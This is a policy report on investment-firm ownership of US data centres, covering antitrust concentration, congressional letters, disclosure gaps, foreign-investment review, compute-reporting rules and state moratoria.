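Under their 2023 guidelines, the American agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. Treating BlackRock's two companies, Aligned and CyrusOne, as one raises the index by 37 points among the 25 largest American owners and by 112 among the 20 that rent out buildings, but the index stays below 1,000 in both groups. Based on these figures, the agencies had little reason to oppose the purchase of Aligned.

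SoftBank's purchase of DigitalBridge raised a different worry, because SoftBank could use DigitalBridge's data centres to favour OpenAI. No authority stopped that deal either.

Investment firms do not have to tell the agencies about many of their links with developers. They do not have to report ordinary loans, or purchases of 10% or less of a company's voting shares made purely as an investment. Blackstone's known purchase of Anthropic shares is far below that limit, and its $9 billion chip deal is a loan.

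### The letters from Congress

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield and KKR about their data centres in letters dated 10 June 2026. She was the only signatory. The letter to Blackstone, which the Senate Banking Committee published, asked for answers by 27 June to five questions:

1. Which data-centre companies does the firm own or invest in, who controls them, and what has it changed in their finances and operations?
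2. What does it do when one of its data centres files for bankruptcy, and what payments did it take from any that failed?
3. What does it own elsewhere in the supply chain, such as campuses and data-destruction businesses?
4. How is it reducing the regulatory risks of owning data centres?
5. How will it ensure that its position in both energy supply and demand does not let it raise energy costs?

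Warren was concerned about debt, electricity bills and environmental damage. She cited research that leveraged buyouts make a company ten times more likely to go bankrupt, but that research covers companies in general and is weak evidence about landlords with 15-year leases to hyperscalers. She gave Blackstone as an example of a firm on both sides of the electricity market, because it bought a power plant in Virginia while controlling up to 1,000 megawatts of data-centre demand in the state.

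Axios' *Sen. Warren wants info on private equity deals for data centers* (2026) notes that Warren alleged no wrongdoing. It also gives a reason to doubt one of her fears, that a firm would raise a utility's prices to cover losses at a bankrupt data centre, since private equity firms have not historically managed their investments that way. The firms declined to comment or had not responded by publication. Neither they nor Warren appear to have published any answers to her questions since, and as a senator in the minority she cannot compel the firms to reply.

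| Date | Signed by | Sent to | Subject | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Warren, Sanders, Blumenthal | BlackRock, Blackstone | purchases of utilities | no published answers found |
| 16 December 2025 | Warren, Van Hollen, Blumenthal | seven companies, including Amazon, CoreWeave and Equinix | electricity bills | replies published in January |
| 10 June 2026 | Warren | BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, KKR | data-centre ownership | no published answers found |
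| 7 December 2026 | Raskin | Elon Musk, QTS | sites and secrecy agreements | QTS said it no longer signs such agreements with local governments |

*As power bills keep climbing, Senators ask BlackRock and Blackstone for answers* (Private Equity Stakeholder Project, 2025) names the signatories of the first letters. The seven companies in the second row are all publicly listed. Their replies included new promises to pay a "fair share" of electricity costs, according to *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

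The most recent letters, from Jamie Raskin, may carry more weight than Warren's because he is the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee and will probably chair it from January, when he could issue subpoenas. *事关数据中心 马斯克、黑石集团被民主党要员盯上* (2026), a report by the Chinese news service Cailian, describes a request for information on every American data centre that Musk's company and QTS directly or indirectly own, operate, fund or plan. Warren did not ask for the data centres' capacity in megawatts, their tenants or the firms' loans to other companies' sites, so even full answers would not have been enough to calculate the firms' market shares.

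### What private ownership hides

Blackstone, KKR and BlackRock are listed companies, but their accounts cover hundreds of investments and reveal little about any one of them. Digital Realty has to publish audited accounts that show its debts and when they fall due. QTS did the same until Blackstone bought it, and now reports mainly to its owner and lenders.

Outsiders learn about private companies mostly when those companies borrow money or sell assets. When Blackstone sold its stake in three Virginia data centres, the public learned their capacity, value and yield because the buyer, Digital Realty, is a listed company. When QTS borrowed against 12 data centres, the rating agency KBRA published their total capacity, their locations and the length of their leases. KBRA described the tenants as investment-grade hyperscalers but did not name them.

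Special-purpose vehicles are harder to trace. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a law requiring them to report their true owners to the government. British companies, by contrast, must normally name on a public register anyone who holds more than 25% of the company.

Non-disclosure agreements often prevent local officials from sharing what they know about data centre projects. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) report that more than 100 Louisiana state employees signed such agreements, and that the governor signed one with a Meta subsidiary over a $50 billion campus. In Bessemer, Alabama, an agreement required officials to destroy the developer's confidential papers on demand. Some agreements keep even the developer's name secret. After the committee's Democrats wrote to Amazon, Google and Oracle in September, the companies said they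 would stop using these agreements, which suggests that public pressure can make local deals more transparent faster than legislation can. But such promises do not reveal who has lent to a project or who controls the fund behind it.

Five facts about each large site would let an outsider measure concentration properly.

| Fact | What it would settle | Who already knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Working megawatts on a set date | size, without unfinished sites | owner, utility |
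| Firm that controls the votes | which companies to count together | fund manager |
| Tenant and end of lease | who can use the site, and when it becomes available | landlord, lenders |
| Owner and number of chips | who controls the computing equipment | chip owner, operator |
| Lenders with more than a tenth of the debt | concentration in financing | the bank administering the loan |

Governments already collect some information about investment funds and data centres. Large American fund managers file a confidential form with the securities regulator about their funds' size and borrowing, but it does not list the megawatts or tenants of any data centres the funds own. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their owner, operator and energy use each year, but it publishes only combined figures.

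In March 2026, American senators asked the federal energy statistics agency to collect annual energy-use reports from data centres. Senator Warren's office (2026) said policymakers and utilities were "operating in the dark" without them. Such reports would help with the first row of the table. A separate request would help with the last row. Four Democratic senators asked the Treasury and the Financial Stability Oversight Council to compel data from institutions exposed to AI debt, according to Bisnow's *4 Democratic Senators Call On Treasury Secretary To Probe Data Center Debt*. This would cover lenders such as Pimco, which Warren's letters to owners did not reach.

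### Foreign state investors

The sovereign wealth funds in these deals hold different kinds of stakes. Kuwait's fund is a partner of Brookfield and KKR, Singapore's GIC owns Anthropic shares, and Abu Dhabi's MGX co-owns Aligned and was among Stargate's first equity backers.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can examine any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also examine a stake of any size that falls short of control in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gains a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions.

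| Foreign state fund's investment | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Money in an American-run fund, with no say over its investments and no technical information | outside review |
| The same, with a seat on the fund's advisory committee | usually still outside review |
| 5% of an AI developer, with a board observer | open to review if the developer's technology or data qualifies |
| 25% of the votes in a company that runs major power plants | must notify CFIUS before closing |
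| Joint control of a data-centre company | open to review, though notice is often voluntary |

Whether the US government can review a foreign investment depends more on the investor's rights than on the amount invested. A state fund could put $5 billion into an American firm's infrastructure fund without a review, while a $50 million stake with an observer seat could trigger one. Investors without formal rights can still have influence, because a firm that hopes to raise money from Kuwait or Abu Dhabi again has a commercial reason to listen to them. The fund exemption is based on the assumption that this influence is small.

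The 2020 regulations of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) list major power plants and data centres at the landing points of undersea cables as critical infrastructure, but not data centres in general. A foreign fund with a minority stake and a board seat at a data centre landlord might therefore escape a review that the same stake in a power company would face. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether it examined a deal or what conditions it set.

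Britain requires investors, foreign or domestic, to get approval before their stake in a company passes 25% in certain sensitive fields, including AI and some data infrastructure. It can also call in smaller stakes for review if they give the investor material influence. In the EU, national governments make the decision.

### Regulating AI through its compute suppliers

None of these reviews shows a government what anyone is training. Large training runs need so many chips that regulators could ask the suppliers instead, and the United States has tried this in two ways.

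President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that threshold takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision. The government would have known where the largest sites were, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

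In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. The rule would not have covered American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or companies that only own a building or lease out chips. It could have covered the computing company that Blackstone and Google are setting up, because that company will sell cloud services.

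Suppliers differ greatly in what they could report.

| Supplier | What it knows | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | the tenant and the power each hall draws | the tenant's customers and their models |
| Chip owner | who leases the chips, and how many | what the chips are doing |
| Cloud operator | the customer, the number of chips and the hours of use | the model and data, if the customer keeps them encrypted |

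At Saline Township, Oracle could tell a regulator how much computing OpenAI used, but Blackstone could report little more than Oracle's lease and the electricity bill. KBRA found that ten of the 12 QTS data centres had triple-net leases, under which the tenant also pays for maintenance, taxes and insurance. Landlords with these leases may be even less involved in daily operations.

A cloud operator can estimate the largest training run a customer could have completed:

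- total operations = number of chips × operations per second for each × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A customer that runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, each at 40% of its top speed of 10^15 operations a second, performs about 10^26 operations, the level above which Biden's order required developers to report a model. The estimate shows only that the customer could have trained such a model. It might instead have been answering users' questions, which is becoming harder to distinguish from training because much of modern training consists of having a model generate answers. If a developer spreads its work over several clouds, as Anthropic does, each operator also sees only part of the total.

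The EU's AI Act avoids some of these problems by requiring developers to report. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers know how many operations they used but could understate the number, so a regulator could check their reports against suppliers' records.

### Whether fewer owners would make the rules easier

A customer-identification rule is easier to enforce on a few companies than on many, and the most useful companies to regulate are the cloud operators. They are concentrated whether or not investment firms own the buildings. Among the 25 largest American owners, the five hyperscalers hold 42% of the capacity. A rule for landlords would have to cover the other 20 companies and would produce much poorer information about how the capacity is used.

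Investment firms could also help governments, because a lender can require a borrower to follow a rule for the life of the loan. A government might ask lenders to finance only cloud companies that identify their customers. The requirement would apply to a neocloud before it bought its first chip, but it would also give Apollo or Pimco an official reason to inspect the business of several rival developers.

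Concentrated ownership would also give the owners more influence over the rules. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that whoever controls finance and infrastructure can shape the terms on which everyone else gets access. The article is conceptual and does not test this claim with data. The mechanism is still plausible, because a regulator that depends on a few companies for its information will find it hard to challenge them, and large companies can absorb compliance costs that would deter a new neocloud. Some cloud companies also compete with their customers. Google, for example, could learn more about Anthropic's plans from a mandatory report and use the information commercially unless the law prohibited it.

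### State moratoria and federal bills

States have so far done more than Washington to restrict data centres. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium, which lasts up to a year, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). It covers new projects that need more than 50 megawatts. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that projects in the state were then waiting for more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections, though not all were data centres.

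In June, New York's legislature had passed a one-year pause with a limit of 20 megawatts, lower than the one in the governor's order, according to a survey of such measures by North Dakota Legislature researchers. The difference matters to investment firms because the governor's order would allow a data centre of a size they finance, while the legislature's limit would block it. The average data centre among the 12 that KBRA rated for QTS would draw about 47 megawatts, including cooling. In early December, a bill with stringent rules for data centres was still making its way to Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

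Maine's legislature approved a freeze on data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project planned at a former mill in Jay, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. A Michigan bill would ban approving or operating data centres until April 2027. That pause would end before the Saline Township campus is due to open, but it could delay projects that still need permits.

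A moratorium on new data centres hurts firms that have bought land but not yet built on it, while helping firms with finished buildings by cutting new supply from all their competitors. The owners could not legally agree among themselves to restrict supply this way. Developers can still build in other states, so the effect on rents is limited unless many states act together.

The federal bill that bears most directly on investment firms is the Stop Wall Street Looting Act, which Warren revived in September 2026. It would make private equity firms responsible for the debts, court judgments and pension obligations of companies they control, according to *Private equity faces challenge from Warren's revived Stop Wall Street Looting Act* (Almazora, 2026). Blackstone could then owe QTS's debts if QTS failed. Firms would have a reason to lend to data-centre companies instead of buying them, so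 they could own less but remain just as important as financiers. At Hyperion, liability would depend heavily on how the bill defines control, because Blue Owl's funds are the majority owners but Meta runs the site.
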